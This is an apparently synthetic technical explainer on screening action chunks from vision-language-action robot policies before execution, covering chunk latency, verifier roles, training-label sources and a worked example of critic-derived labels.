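# Pre-execution safety screening of action chunks from vision-language-action robot policies

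## What is checked, and at what point

Pre-execution screening is a safety technique for robots whose movements come from a learned model. A component called a screen scores a short sequence of proposed movements before the motors receive it, and the score determines whether the robot carries the sequence out. Researchers also call this component a verifier, a monitor or a guard.

The learned model is typically a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, which maps camera images, the robot's state (such as its joint and gripper positions) and a plain-language instruction to robot commands. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review of the field, reserves the name for systems that generate control commands directly, and excludes models that only choose from a list of ready-made skills. This distinction matters for safety because engineers can test every skill on a list in advance,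 whereas a VLA policy generates new, unvetted commands each time.

In one set-up in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a Franka Panda arm received seven joint velocities and a gripper position fifteen times a second. Other policies output positions and orientations for the end of the arm. The robot's control system then works out the joint movements, as explained in *MANGO* (2026), a paper on automated testing of VLA models.

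### Chunks and old observations

Most current policies output an action chunk, a sequence of future commands produced in one call. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution*, explain that querying a large model at every control step takes a lot of computation and that useful movement needs coordination over many steps. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adds that chunks reduce compounding errors, the small mistakes that build on one another when a policy predicts one command at a time. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) credits Transformer-based action chunking to ACT, a policy that learned fine-grained movements better than policies that predict single actions.

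The drawback is that the policy predicts the whole chunk from one observation. The prediction horizon, *H*, is the number of commands in a chunk. The execution horizon, *K*, is the number the robot executes before it takes in a new observation and replans, and it can be smaller than *H*. At a control rate of *f* commands per second, the robot executes these *K* commands in *K/f* seconds.

On the Franka arm of Hsieh and colleagues, *H* was 16, *K* was 8 and *f* was 15, so the robot followed each chunk for about half a second. The workstation requested the next chunk two steps before it was needed, to hide network delay. If that chunk arrived on time, its first command was based on an observation two steps old, and by the eighth command the observation was nine steps, or 0.6 seconds, old. A gripper moving at 10 centimetres per second covers 6 centimetres in that time, which is most of the width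 of a cup.

Some of this delay is a choice about scheduling. *SR-VLA* (2026) writes the pause between two chunks as

*T*<sub>stall</sub> = max(0, *T*<sub>inf</sub> − *T*<sub>hidden</sub>),

where *T*<sub>inf</sub> is the time needed to prepare the next chunk and *T*<sub>hidden</sub> is the part of that time during which the robot is still executing the old one. In synchronous execution *T*<sub>hidden</sub> is zero, and the robot stands still while the policy computes. Asynchronous execution starts the computation early and shortens the pause, but the new chunk then begins from a state that the policy never received as input. *VLASH* (2025) describes the result as unstable and discontinuous motion. A screen that scores chunks between policy and robot adds its own running time to *T*<sub>inf</sub>.

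The more of a chunk a robot executes before replanning, the older the observations it acts on, and this can lower task success. Kim and colleagues varied the execution horizon of the VLA policy π0, with chunks of 50 commands, on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. Average success was about 92% when the robot executed 5 commands per chunk, 93% at 10 and only 76% at 50. Replanning more often does not always help, however. In conveyor-belt experiments, Li, Han and colleagues (*What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, 2026) found that one version of the policy π0.5 barely moved during the first steps of each chunk. When it replanned early, it saw nearly the same scene and produced the same slow start again. On a fixed replanning schedule, a delicate stage of the task, such as closing a gripper, may also fall late in a chunk, and the robot then has to execute it from a stale plan (*Continue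 or Replan?*, 2026).

### One decision cycle

Suppose a robot is told to pick up a cup. Its gripper is open, a few centimetres from the cup, and about to close. With a screen in place, one cycle runs as follows.

1. The cameras record the scene, and the joint sensors report the position of the arm.
2. The policy computes a chunk from these inputs: a few commands forward, a command to close the gripper, then a lift. Until the robot runs it, this chunk is only a candidate.
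3. The screen receives the observation together with the candidate and returns a score. In some systems this is a safety confidence between 0 and 1, where a high value favours execution; in others it is a risk or a probability of failure, and a high value counts against it.
4. The system compares the score with a threshold and accepts or rejects the candidate.
5. After an acceptance the robot executes the first *K* commands. After a rejection it executes none of them, and the system falls back on something else, such as a new sample from the policy, a retreat or a stop.
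6. The cameras record the scene again, and the cycle restarts.

The screen needs both the scene and the commands, because neither is dangerous by itself. For example, closing the gripper at the sixth command is right if the cup is three centimetres away but wrong if it is six. Hsieh and colleagues saw their unscreened policy make this kind of mistake when a soft toy lay farther away than usual, sometimes closing the gripper before reaching it. Screening does not update the observation, so if somebody moves the cup after the cameras have recorded it, the score is based on the cup's old position.

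Four systems from 2026 check actions at different points. *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lets everything through during a short warm-up, then scores every chunk of five commands. If the score is too low, the policy has to sample another chunk. *ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) stays inactive until the planned chunk contains a closing of the gripper no more than half a second ahead. It then predicts the outcome and can abort before contact. It monitors ACT, which is not a VLA policy, but it reads only camera images and the planned chunk, so in principle it could monitor a VLA policy in the same way.

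HDH, the verifier of Hsieh and colleagues, scores two candidates at every query, and the robot executes the higher-scoring one. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checks every chunk from a world-action model, which is related to a VLA policy but predicts future images as well as actions. Its screen, Safe-Guard, triggers a short retreat of the arm when the risk is high.

### Three jobs under one name

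Papers in this area use "verification" for three different tasks, and a screen that does one of them well may be no use for the others.

One screening task is to accept or reject a single candidate action chunk, as ContactGuard and WAtcher do. The threshold is fixed, so a given score must mean roughly the same thing in every scene. The result may be that the robot should execute nothing.

Another is to choose the best of several candidates, as HDH does. Only the order of the scores matters. If the two candidates for the cup score 0.2 and 0.1, the robot executes the one with 0.2, even if both would close the gripper on empty air. A system that only chooses gives no protection when all the candidates are bad. Pre-VLA combines choosing with rejecting. It rejects candidates below its threshold, but if it rejects all five samples in its budget, the robot executes the one with the highest predicted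 advantage (a measure of how much better an action is than a learned critic expected). Protection against a poor chunk then depends only on how well the candidates are ranked.

The last task is to decide how much of a chunk to execute. Kim and colleagues built a verifier that scores longer and longer prefixes of the chunk and stops at the first one that scores below a threshold. In the cup example, it might allow the approach but require a new observation before the gripper closes. The rule always allows at least the shortest candidate prefix, so it can shorten a chunk but cannot reject it entirely.

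Several other methods set the execution horizon from signals inside the policy. *VLA Knows Its Limits* uses the policy's attention weights and shortens the horizon during grasping and placing. Such signals are weak evidence about safety. Kim and colleagues show a missed grasp in which the policy consistently produced the same wrong plan and a model accurately predicted its consequences. Li and colleagues tested a method that ends a chunk early when the policy's actions are uncertain, and it never beat the best fixed horizon on their conveyor belt. The policy's uncertainty could be low even when the object was about to move away.

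### Neighbouring techniques

Detecting a failure already under way is a different task from screening an action before execution. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, separates gates that sit immediately before physical execution from monitors that watch whether the robot has entered, or is about to enter, a failure state. Such a monitor might report that the gripper is empty or that the cup has tipped over. This helps with stopping and recovering, but the report comes after the cup has moved. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), another survey, warns that the time spent on diagnosis may itself cause the collision the monitor is meant to prevent.

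Screens and monitors overlap somewhat. SAFE, a 2025 detector that predicts task failure from a VLA policy's internal features, is mainly a monitor, but Zheng and colleagues ran it as a comparison at the same moment as their own check, just before the gripper closed. Whether a detector works as a screen depends a good deal on where an engineer puts it and whether its score responds to the particular chunk waiting to run.

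Retraining is the other related approach. SafeVLA, also from 2025, uses reinforcement learning under safety constraints to change the policy. A screen leaves the policy's weights unchanged, so an engineer can attach it to a finished policy and later remove or replace it. However, a screen can only block or select from the actions the policy generates. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that after ContactGuard aborts an action, the cup remains upright on the table and another module has to finish the task.

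### From safety critics to VLA screens

Screening actions before execution is older than VLA policies. It comes from reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error and some errors cause damage. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trained a critic, a model that estimates what to expect from a given state, to give a deliberately cautious estimate of safety. The aim was to bound the likelihood of catastrophic failure during training.

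*Recovery RL* (2020) uses a task policy to pursue the reward and a recovery policy to guide the robot back to safety when a constraint violation is likely. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states the decision rule explicitly: both policies propose an action, a safety critic evaluates the task policy's action, and the recovery action replaces it if the critic does not rate it as safe. This is already the cycle of proposing, scoring and accepting or rejecting, applied to one action at a time.

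A VLA policy has usually finished learning by the time it is checked, so the check now guards deployment rather than exploration. Each check also covers a whole chunk, so there are fewer decisions, and each commits the robot to more motion. Much of the early work on VLA policies focused on choosing among candidate actions. According to Hsieh and colleagues, V-GPS (2024) reranked sampled actions with a value function learned from recorded data, and RoboMonkey and RoVer (both 2025) trained evaluators to pick among a policy's candidates. Refusal is more prominent in the systems of 2026, some of which borrow openly from the older work. Shan and colleagues cite *Recovery RL* as the model for WAtcher's retreat, and Sun and colleagues derive Pre-VLA's training labels from a reinforcement-learning critic.

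### Two errors, and what "invalid" means

A screen that accepts or rejects can be wrong in two ways. It can accept an invalid chunk, that is, one that the labelling rule marks for rejection, or it can reject a valid one. The corresponding rates are

false pass rate = invalid chunks accepted / all invalid chunks,

false reject rate = valid chunks rejected / all valid chunks.

In 50 live cup grasps by Zheng and colleagues, ContactGuard passed 3 of the 25 that failed and flagged 2 of the 25 that succeeded, for a false pass rate of 12% and a false reject rate of 8%. ContactGuard's "false-abort rate" is the same as the false reject rate, and the "recall" or "share of hazards detected" in other tables is one minus the false pass rate.

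The two errors are rarely equally harmful. A false pass may break the cup, while a false reject usually delays the task, although a robot that keeps stopping may never finish. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* lists frequent false stops as a drawback of overly conservative monitors. False rejects are also harder to notice in ordinary use, because the robot never executes the chunk that would have turned out well.

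Both rates depend on what counts as invalid, and dangerous chunks need to be distinguished from unproductive ones. A gripper that closes three centimetres short of the cup fails at the task but does no harm. A gripper that pushes the cup off the table fails at the task and causes damage. A chunk can also be both productive and dangerous, as when the arm delivers the cup correctly but its elbow knocks over a glass.

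The four systems would label these cases differently. HDH learns from whether the whole episode succeeded, so the broken glass does not count against a chunk if the cup arrives. Shan and colleagues label chunks from recorded physical events, such as unintended contacts and falls, and state that task failure alone is not a hazard, so closing on empty air is acceptable under their rule. ContactGuard's labels mark failed grasps, whether or not anything was damaged. Sun and colleagues apply a single cut-off to a critic's estimate that includes a penalty for collisions and drops, so their invalid class mixes dangerous chunks with merely poor ones. False pass rates are therefore not comparable across these systems, even when the robot and the task are the same.

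## Deciding what counts as unsafe and labelling the training data

Engineers train a screen on examples that each contain a scene, an action chunk and a label of 1 if the chunk is acceptable or 0 if it is not. Training moves the screen's score towards the share of similar examples labelled 1, so what the score measures depends on the labelling rule. If the rule marks only missed grasps as bad, a low score predicts a missed grasp, and breaking a glass will not lower the score, however much data the engineers add.

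Task success and safety need separate labels. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a safety benchmark for VLA policies, records for each episode whether the robot completed the task and whether a serious safety violation occurred. This gives four outcomes: safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. Training a pre-execution screen requires the safety label, and requires it for each action chunk rather than for the whole episode.

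Labels can come from physical events recorded during execution, the episode's final result, people watching the recordings, or successful episodes alone. Sun and colleagues instead use a critic to compute theirs, because they consider human annotation too expensive and unable to cover complex physical dynamics.

### Recorded physical events

Shan and colleagues label WAtcher's training data by deliberately causing accidents and recording them. Their pipeline picks a task, an arrangement of objects and a random seed, then restores a saved state from a successful expert demonstration, such as the moment when the arm is carrying a cup across the table.

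The pipeline next alters the chunk that the expert would have executed. Generic alterations shift the commands, speed them up, delay one of two arms or hold an outdated command. Others are meant to cause a particular accident. The pipeline may push the approach deeper into an object, lower the gripper's target into the table, or open the gripper slightly during transport so that the object slips.

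Simulators execute these candidates in parallel, with minimal rendering to save time. When a candidate causes an event, the pipeline returns to the saved state and replays it with full rendering. The replay records the camera views, joint states, all contacts, object heights and the step at which the event happened. The pipeline runs in two simulated environments, LIBERO and RoboTwin 2.0 (a benchmark of two-armed tasks), and on a real UR7e arm, where a person verifies the labels.

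Each labelled example, called a window, combines one scene with one candidate chunk. A window counts as risky if its execution records one of four hazard types:

- **Unintended contact:** the robot, or something it holds, hits the table, another object or the robot itself.
- **Loss of support:** an object drops after an early release, a slip or a failed attempt to hang it up.
- **Generic motion error:** a shifted, accelerated, delayed or outdated command causes one of these events or breaks a motion limit.
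- **Semantic danger:** a knife touches a person's hand, for example, or a sharp object comes within 5 centimetres of a model animal.

The outcome determines a window's label, even when the pipeline has altered the actions. If an alteration opens the gripper slightly but the cup stays put, the window counts as safe. If every altered window were labelled unsafe, the screen could learn to recognise the pipeline's alterations, which would be of little use on chunks that come straight from a policy.

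The recorded step also shows which commands in the chunk were hazardous. Safe-Guard, WAtcher's screen, trains on these finer labels too. Training without them lowered its balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of hazards detected and the share of safe chunks accepted) by 2.5 points on a 300-question benchmark.

GPT-6-Astra, an OpenAI model working as a coding agent, reviews ambiguous windows, and the pipeline removes those that remain unresolved. The final dataset has 25,434 windows, of which 7,392 (29%) are risky. This proportion depends on how many accidents the pipeline staged and is weak evidence of how often a policy causes them.

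In a blind audit, two human annotators agreed with the labels on 95.7% of 300 random windows. If the other 13 or so are labelling errors and the sample is representative, roughly 1,100 windows in the whole dataset are mislabelled. Removing the unresolved cases also makes the data less ambiguous than the situations a robot will meet.

Saved states also let the pipeline execute several chunks from exactly the same scene. The 300-question benchmark includes 101 pairs that differ only in the candidate chunk. A screen that had only learned to recognise difficult scenes would judge both the same. When Shan and colleagues gave Safe-Guard the candidate from a different window, its balanced accuracy fell by 36.8 points, so it does use the commands.

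The main drawback of event labels is that collecting them requires letting accidents happen. In simulation this takes computing time, but on a real arm it breaks things. Shan and colleagues adapted Safe-Guard to the UR7e arm with only 258 human-verified windows. The labels also cover only the tasks and accidents that the designers chose to stage. Safe-Guard's balanced accuracy was 92.1% on new windows from the main collection, but 75.9% on four tasks outside the training data.

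Delayed consequences are harder to capture. In the benchmark, an event counts only if it happens within the chunk, which lasts about a second, or if an object falls within half a second of its release. If a cup left at the edge of a table slides off much later, the chunk that put it there still counts as safe.

### Why task failure alone is not a hazard

WAtcher's labelling rule does not count near-contact motion, intended grasps or task failure as unsafe. Exempting task failure suits a system that retreats after rejecting an action chunk, because the policy can try again after a missed grasp, and a retreat would waste time without preventing damage.

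Labelling every task failure as unsafe would penalise caution. A robot that stops in front of a child's hand fails to deliver the cup, and this rule would give the stop the same label as a collision. *ForesightSafety-VLA* separates conservative failures from those that create additional physical risk for a similar reason.

Collisions are also easier to assign to a single chunk than task failures, because a collision happens at a particular moment. Whether the task fails depends on everything the policy does afterwards, which cannot be determined from a window of about a second. An engineer who also wants to reject harmless but useless chunks needs a separate score for that.

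### Dangers that depend on what the object is

A robot may make exactly the same movement whether it is carrying a sponge or a knife towards a person's hand. A contact sensor reads zero in both cases until the object touches the hand, and even then the force may be small. Shan and colleagues call such cases semantic dangers because the danger depends on what the object is.

One pipeline stages unsafe cases by moving a knife towards a hand or a sharp object towards a model animal, then labels them according to which objects are involved and how far apart they are. This is easy in simulation because the simulator records each object's identity and position. On a real robot, a person or another model has to recognise the knife and the hand.

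People also have to think of each danger in advance, and a rule for knives and hands does not cover a bottle of bleach tilted over a pan of soup. General multimodal models may not fill this gap reliably. The ten that Shan and colleagues tested without further training reached at most 73.0% balanced accuracy on the 300 questions. On the knife questions, their answers reflected the presence of the knife but took too little account of the hand's position. However, the questions required predicting what would happen, which is harder than labelling an execution that has already taken place.

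### Episode outcomes and the credit problem

The easiest label to collect is whether the robot completed the task. Hsieh and colleagues trained HDH on this label alone, using 100 episodes per task in simulation and 150 episodes in total on the real robot. On the real robot, an operator marked each episode as a success, a failure, an intervention or an error. The team counted interventions as failures, discarded the errors, and labelled every remaining chunk with the result of its episode.

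Outcome labelling marks every chunk in a failed episode as bad, because the result applies to the whole episode and does not identify the chunk responsible. This is called the credit problem. Suppose an episode has 40 chunks and fails because chunk 31 knocks over a cup. The first 30 chunks were a normal approach, and the last nine moved the arm after the cup had fallen, so 39 of the 40 labels are wrong for a screen that has to stop the chunk that does the damage.

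HDH's score estimates the probability that the task will eventually succeed if the robot executes this chunk and the policy then continues as usual, so its labels are noisy rather than wrong. If a policy fails in one episode out of five, ordinary approach chunks carry a bad label about 20% of the time and their score settles near 0.8, while chunks that hit the cup nearly always carry a bad label and score close to 0. With enough data, the scores distinguish the two kinds of chunk. But with 100 episodes and 20 failures, the training data contains only 20 harmful chunks among 800 with bad labels. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that terminal outcomes provide coarse supervision.

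Time limits add more noise to the labels. An episode on their real robot could last 600 commands, or 75 chunks of eight, and if the robot ran out of time, they labelled all 75 bad. *SAFE* (2025), the paper on the failure detector of that name, describes episodes that a human annotator did not consider failures until the last moment. In these episodes, the policy was probably on the right track but ran out of time.

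*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines when failures begin on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks. On average, failure began 40% of the way through a failed episode for OpenVLA, another VLA policy, and 48% of the way through for π0. These times are approximate because a language model, GPT-5.2, supplied them. In plots of the policies' internal features, good and bad steps overlapped heavily under outcome labels, but separated much more clearly once the steps before the failure were relabelled as normal.

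### Finding the bad chunk without step labels

One remedy is multiple-instance learning, which treats the episode as a bag of chunks. If the bag is labelled bad, at least one chunk in it is bad, and the model has to learn which. Park and colleagues apply this idea to a failure score. Training pushes the highest score in each failed episode above the highest score in successful ones. It also finds the point where the score rises most sharply and pushes the average after that point above the average before it.

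The detector is never given the time of failure, yet its output rose most sharply on average 42% of the way through failed OpenVLA episodes and 47% of the way through failed π0 episodes, close to the annotated times. For OpenVLA, training with the annotated times barely changed the detector's balanced accuracy on familiar tasks (85.4%, against 85.2% without them). Much of the credit problem therefore seems solvable without step labels when the label is task failure. The method still relies on differences between failed and successful episodes, so it cannot find a hazard that occurs in both.

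Kim and colleagues use a product. Their verifier gives each short block of commands a validity *q* between 0 and 1, and an episode of *n* blocks scores

*S* = *q*<sub>1</sub> × *q*<sub>2</sub> × … × *q*<sub>n</sub>.

In a successful episode, training raises every block's score *q*. In a failed one, it lowers only the product of the scores, *S*, so most blocks can in principle keep a high score. However, with 40 blocks, *S* can fall to 0.1 either if one block scores 0.1 and the rest score 1, or if every block scores 0.944. To favour the first case, training adds a penalty that grows with the sum of 1 − *q* over all blocks. This sum is 0.9 in the first case and about 2.2 in the second.

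Without this penalty, average success on LIBERO fell from 94.65% to 83.65%. The penalty may not account for the whole difference, because Kim and colleagues kept the acceptance threshold at 0.90 for both versions, and even the full verifier lost 5 to 9 points when they moved the threshold by 0.01.

*ValueFormer* (2026), which trains a model to estimate task progress, also records how many stages the robot completed before the mistake in each failed episode. It assumes that all stages take equally long. If the cup task had four stages and the robot failed in the last, the failing stage would begin at chunk 31, and the 30 chunks before it would get the same labels as in a successful episode. The estimate is rough when stages differ in length, but it removes most of the wrong labels in this example.

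### The opposite error in successful episodes

Now suppose that chunk 31 clips the cup, the cup rocks and settles, and the robot delivers it. Outcome labelling marks all 40 chunks as good, including chunk 31. Near misses like this teach the screen to accept dangerous chunks, which is usually worse than learning to reject harmless ones from failed episodes.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) shows two such episodes, both of which count as successes. In one, the contact force rises sharply and the violation is over within a single control step. In the other, the robot displaces an object unrelated to the task, and the object stays displaced until the end of the episode.

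*SafeStage* (2026) found a safety violation in 70.84% of the successful episodes of four policies. The benchmark assigns safety requirements to its scenarios, so the share in everyday tasks may well be lower. In robot navigation, *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) found contact in 38.5% to 56.8% of successful episodes across six agents, in a simulator that lets an agent slide along obstacles after hitting them. Navigation differs from manipulation, but labelling every successful episode as safe would be an error in both.

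Event labels mark collisions but not every near miss. WAtcher's rules treat near-contact motion as safe, so a chunk that passes a millimetre from a glass gets the same label as one that passes 20 centimetres away. Engineers who want a safety margin have to write it into the rule as a distance, as Shan and colleagues did for sharp objects near animals.

### Human labels

People can correct both errors by marking when something goes wrong and when the robot recovers. For *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) inspected 500 episodes from each of three policies frame by frame. They noted when the robot first clearly departed from the task and, if it still succeeded, when it returned to normal. In the failed cup episode, this method would mark chunks 31 to 40 as bad but not the first 30.

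Labelling individual steps by hand is slow, so Ma and colleagues limited their detector to step labels for 15% of the episodes from its training tasks. They first trained it on warning signs that are easy to compute from the chunks, such as disagreement between consecutive chunks or unusually large commands. They then used the human labels for the episodes where the detector's predictions were least certain.

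AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen failure step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. For π0 on unfamiliar tasks, the best version reached an AUROC of 90.5%, against 76.6% for a SAFE detector trained on episode outcomes. The same kind of network trained on the same number of human labels, but without the easily obtained signals, reached only 61.8%. For OpenVLA the advantage disappeared, at 66.5% against 67.7% for the best SAFE detector.

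The automatic signals could not replace human labels. Used alone with that network, they gave 30.7% for π0, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because π0 often failed by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, which kept its consecutive chunks consistent with each other.

Human labels also depend on the question the annotators answer. Ma and colleagues looked for lost progress, so an idle robot counted as failing, while a robot that knocked over a glass but still completed its delivery could count as normal. ContactGuard's grasp labels are similarly limited because they record only whether the grasp failed. For a safety screen, annotators need a written list of hazards. Having them check automatic labels, as in WAtcher's audit, may take less work than producing every label by hand.

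### Successful data only

If a team has no failures from a new robot and doesn't want to cause any, it can still train a detector on successful episodes to flag whatever looks different from them. FAIL-Detect (2025) works roughly this way. Shan and colleagues tested a detector of this kind on 1,352 new windows. It found 39.2% of the hazards and raised false alarms on 10.8% of the safe candidates.

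Failures are harder to detect on unfamiliar tasks. Park and colleagues compared five detectors that treat successful behaviour as normal and deviations from it as failures. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 75.8% on OpenVLA's familiar tasks but only 63.9% on new ones. Their own method, which also learns from failed episodes, reached 85.2% on familiar tasks and 83.4% on new ones.

Unfamiliarity does not reliably indicate danger. A detour around a misplaced chair looks strange but may be safe, while a gripper opened a few millimetres too wide looks normal until the cup slips. *SafeStage* found that successful episodes can also contain safety violations. A detector trained on these episodes learns to treat the violations as normal, so engineers would first have to remove the unsafe episodes, which again requires event records or human reviewers.

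### Matching the label to the purpose

| Purpose of the screen | Suitable label source | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent collisions, slips and drops | Recorded events, as used by Shan and colleagues | Staged accidents, mostly practical in simulation | Delayed harm, near misses and accidents nobody staged |
| Prevent semantic dangers | Events defined by object identity and distance, with human checks | A written rule for each danger | Combinations missing from the rules |
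| Choose the candidate most likely to complete the task | Episode outcomes, as used by Hsieh and colleagues | Many complete episodes | Which chunk was responsible, and harm in successful episodes |
| Decide how much of a chunk to execute | Episode outcomes with a term that localises the failure, as used by Kim and colleagues | Many complete episodes and more complicated training | Harm in successful episodes |
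| Detect when the robot goes off task | Human labels for the start and end of each deviation, as used by Ma and colleagues | Frame-by-frame inspection | Hazards outside the annotators' instructions |
| Flag unusual behaviour before any failures are available | Successful episodes, checked for hidden violations | Low, apart from the checking | Dangerous chunks that look ordinary |

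## Scoring chunks with a critic

Event records and episode outcomes don't provide individual judgements for most chunks. A critic can provide them because it estimates how well the robot is likely to do from any point in a task, including long stretches without notable events. Pre-VLA converts these estimates into valid and invalid labels for training a screen, while HDH and several related systems use them to rank candidate chunks and execute the best one.

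### Value, action value and advantage

A critic's estimates concern rewards, the numbers that a reinforcement-learning environment returns after each command. Suppose the robot earns 1 for delivering the cup and 0 for everything else. The value of a situation *s* is the total reward to expect from there on if the policy keeps choosing the actions:

*V*(*s*) = average of (*r*<sub>0</sub> + *γr*<sub>1</sub> + *γ*<sup>2</sup>*r*<sub>2</sub> + …).

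Here *r*<sub>0</sub> is the reward for the next command, *r*<sub>1</sub> the reward for the one after it, and so on. The discount factor *γ*, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At *γ* = 0.99, a reward 50 commands away counts for about 0.61. A value of 0.60 could therefore mean an almost certain delivery in 50 commands or a 60% chance of an immediate one.

The action value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the same average when the robot first executes a particular action or chunk *a* and then goes back to following the policy. The advantage is the difference between the two:

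*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*).

If the cup scene has a value of 0.60 and a chunk has an action value of 0.45, the chunk's advantage is −0.15, so it is worse than the policy's average from that scene. Advantage is relative to the starting scene. When the policy is already almost certain to fail, even a terrible chunk has an advantage close to zero, because the value can hardly drop any further.

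Critics learn these quantities from recorded episodes. A Monte Carlo critic uses the actual result of the completed episode as its target, which varies a lot from episode to episode. A bootstrapped critic uses the reward just received plus its own discounted estimate for the next situation. This target is steadier but includes the errors in the critic's estimate.

### How Pre-VLA derives its labels

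Sun and colleagues took a critic trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and applied it to recorded episodes on LIBERO. This gave them labels for 1,284,485 chunks. For a chunk of *K* commands, the calculation starts with

*A* = *r*<sub>0</sub> + *γr*<sub>1</sub> + … + *γ*<sup>*K*−1</sup>*r*<sub>*K*−1</sub> + *γ*<sup>*K*</sup>*M V*<sub>after</sub> − *V*<sub>before</sub>.

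The first terms add up the rewards collected during the chunk. The next term adds the discounted value of the state after the chunk, and the last subtracts the value of the state before it. Apart from *M*, this is a standard estimate of the advantage, with the observed rewards and the discounted value of the final state replacing the unknown action value.

The formula depends on *V*<sub>after</sub>, so it only works for chunks the robot has already executed. Pre-VLA therefore trains a separate network to predict the label from the scene and the candidate chunk alone.

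The factor *M* is a mask that equals 0 if the robot collides with something or drops an object at any step of the chunk, and 1 otherwise. Without it, the critic might give a high value to the moment after a collision, for instance because the gripper is close to the cup it knocked over. Setting *M* to 0 removes that future value from the sum.

Accidents often begin before the chunk in which they happen, so Sun and colleagues also penalise the chunks leading up to one. If the episode fails and the failure comes *g* steps after the end of the chunk, they subtract

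*F* = exp(−*g*/3), for *g* from 0 to 20.

The penalty is 1 when the failure occurs at the chunk's last step, 0.37 when it occurs three steps later, and 0.04 when it occurs ten steps later. Although the window is 20 steps long, nearly all the effect falls within two chunks of the failure. A failure inside the chunk but before its last step makes *g* negative and brings no penalty, so only the mask can handle this case.

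Rewards and values can have different scales in different tasks. To make one cut-off usable for all of them, the method subtracts the task's mean *μ* and divides by its standard deviation *σ*:

*Ã* = (*A* − *F* − *μ*) / *σ*.

Adding a constant of 0.0001 to *σ* prevents division by zero. A chunk counts as valid if *Ã* is at least −0.21. About 5% of the chunks were invalid. If the scores were normally distributed, about 42% would fall below −0.21, so the actual distribution must be far from normal, with most scores close together and a few far away.

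### A worked example

Sun and colleagues used *K* = 5 and *γ* = 0.99 but did not report the reward function or each task's mean and standard deviation. The cases below assume zero rewards during the chunk, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.25. In every case with a failure, the whole episode also fails.

| Value before | What happens | *A* − *F* | *Ã* | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | No accident, value stays at 0.60 | −0.029 | −0.12 | Valid |
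| 0.60 | No accident, value falls to 0.55 | −0.077 | −0.31 | Invalid |
| 0.60 | Value falls to 0.55, failure three steps after the chunk | −0.445 | −1.78 | Invalid |
| 0.60 | Collision before the chunk's last step | −0.600 | −2.40 | Invalid |
| 0.60 | Collision at the chunk's last step | −1.600 | −6.40 | Invalid |
| 0.05 | Value stays at 0.05, failure three steps after the chunk | −0.370 | −1.48 | Invalid |
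| 0.05 | Collision before the chunk's last step | −0.050 | −0.20 | Valid |

In the second case the gripper might simply drift a little away from the cup. Nothing touches anything, but the expected reward falls from 0.60 to 0.55, and after discounting the advantage is

0.99<sup>5</sup> × 0.55 − 0.60 = −0.077.

Dividing by 0.25 gives −0.31, which is below the cut. A harmless chunk that starts at a value of 0.60 must end at about 0.576 or higher to count as valid, so a critic error of 0.02 or 0.03 is enough to change the label.

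The last case, a collision before the final step, is more troubling. The mask deletes the future value and there is no penalty, so only −*V*<sub>before</sub> remains. This is a large loss if the robot started from a value of 0.60. But if it started below 0.0525, the score stays above −0.21 and the chunk is labeled valid despite the collision. In the same scene, a chunk that ended safely three steps before the accident would get an invalid label.

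These cases follow from the published equations only if the reward has no collision term. A reward of −1 at the moment of impact would take the last case from −0.20 to below −4. The actual reward quite possibly included such a term, since rewards in PPO training often do, but the labelling formula does not guarantee it.

Low values are also not rare in the data. A critic assigns them to situations from which the policy seldom succeeds, such as an arm wedged against a shelf or a cup already tilting in the gripper, and a further collision is fairly likely in such situations. The task's mean can widen the range of values from which a collision passes. If the average chunk in a task has an advantage of −0.1, standardisation subtracts that mean, which adds 0.1 to each chunk's advantage, and a collision from any value up to 0.1525 would pass.

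The notation also includes the candidate chunk in the critic's input, whereas PPO critics normally evaluate the situation alone. If this critic did take the chunk as input, a foreseeably bad chunk would already lower *V*<sub>before</sub> and so be penalized less.

### What a "safety confidence" built on these labels measures

The network trained on these labels outputs what Sun and colleagues call a safety confidence. Given how the labels arise, this score estimates whether a chunk maintains the expected reward about as well as other chunks in the same task. Collisions and drops usually lower the score, but drifting or moving too slowly can as well.

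Pre-VLA's results fit this reading. The screen accepted 84% of the chunks in 60 successful episodes and 52% of those in 60 failed ones, so its score follows task success. In closed-loop tests, Pre-VLA raised average success over the unscreened policy, while choosing a resampled candidate at random did not consistently improve it, so the critic's labels carry information about which chunks are worth executing. However, the closed-loop comparison measured successes, steps and time, but not collisions.

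The same caution applies to Pre-VLA's false pass rate of 2%, which measures agreement with the critic's labels. If the formula marks a collision as valid and the screen accepts it, the results count that decision as correct. Sun and colleagues also note that the critic may be biased when the policy meets conditions far from those in training.

An engineer who wants the score to measure safety could change the labels with little work, either by marking every chunk with a recorded collision or drop as invalid, whatever its advantage, or by extending the penalty *F* to failures inside the chunk. Harmless but unproductive chunks would still count as invalid. This matters less when a rejection only triggers another sample than when it stops the robot.

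### Ranking candidates by predicted success

Ranking candidates needs no cut-off, so a much simpler training signal can work. In symbols, the predicted chance of success that HDH, the verifier of Hsieh and colleagues, gives each candidate is

*Q*(*x*, *U*) = Pr(success | *x*, *U*, then the policy).

Here *x* is the current scene and recent history, and *U* is the eight commands the robot would execute. This is an action value with a reward of 1 for success and no discounting, so a slow success within the time limit counts as much as a fast one.

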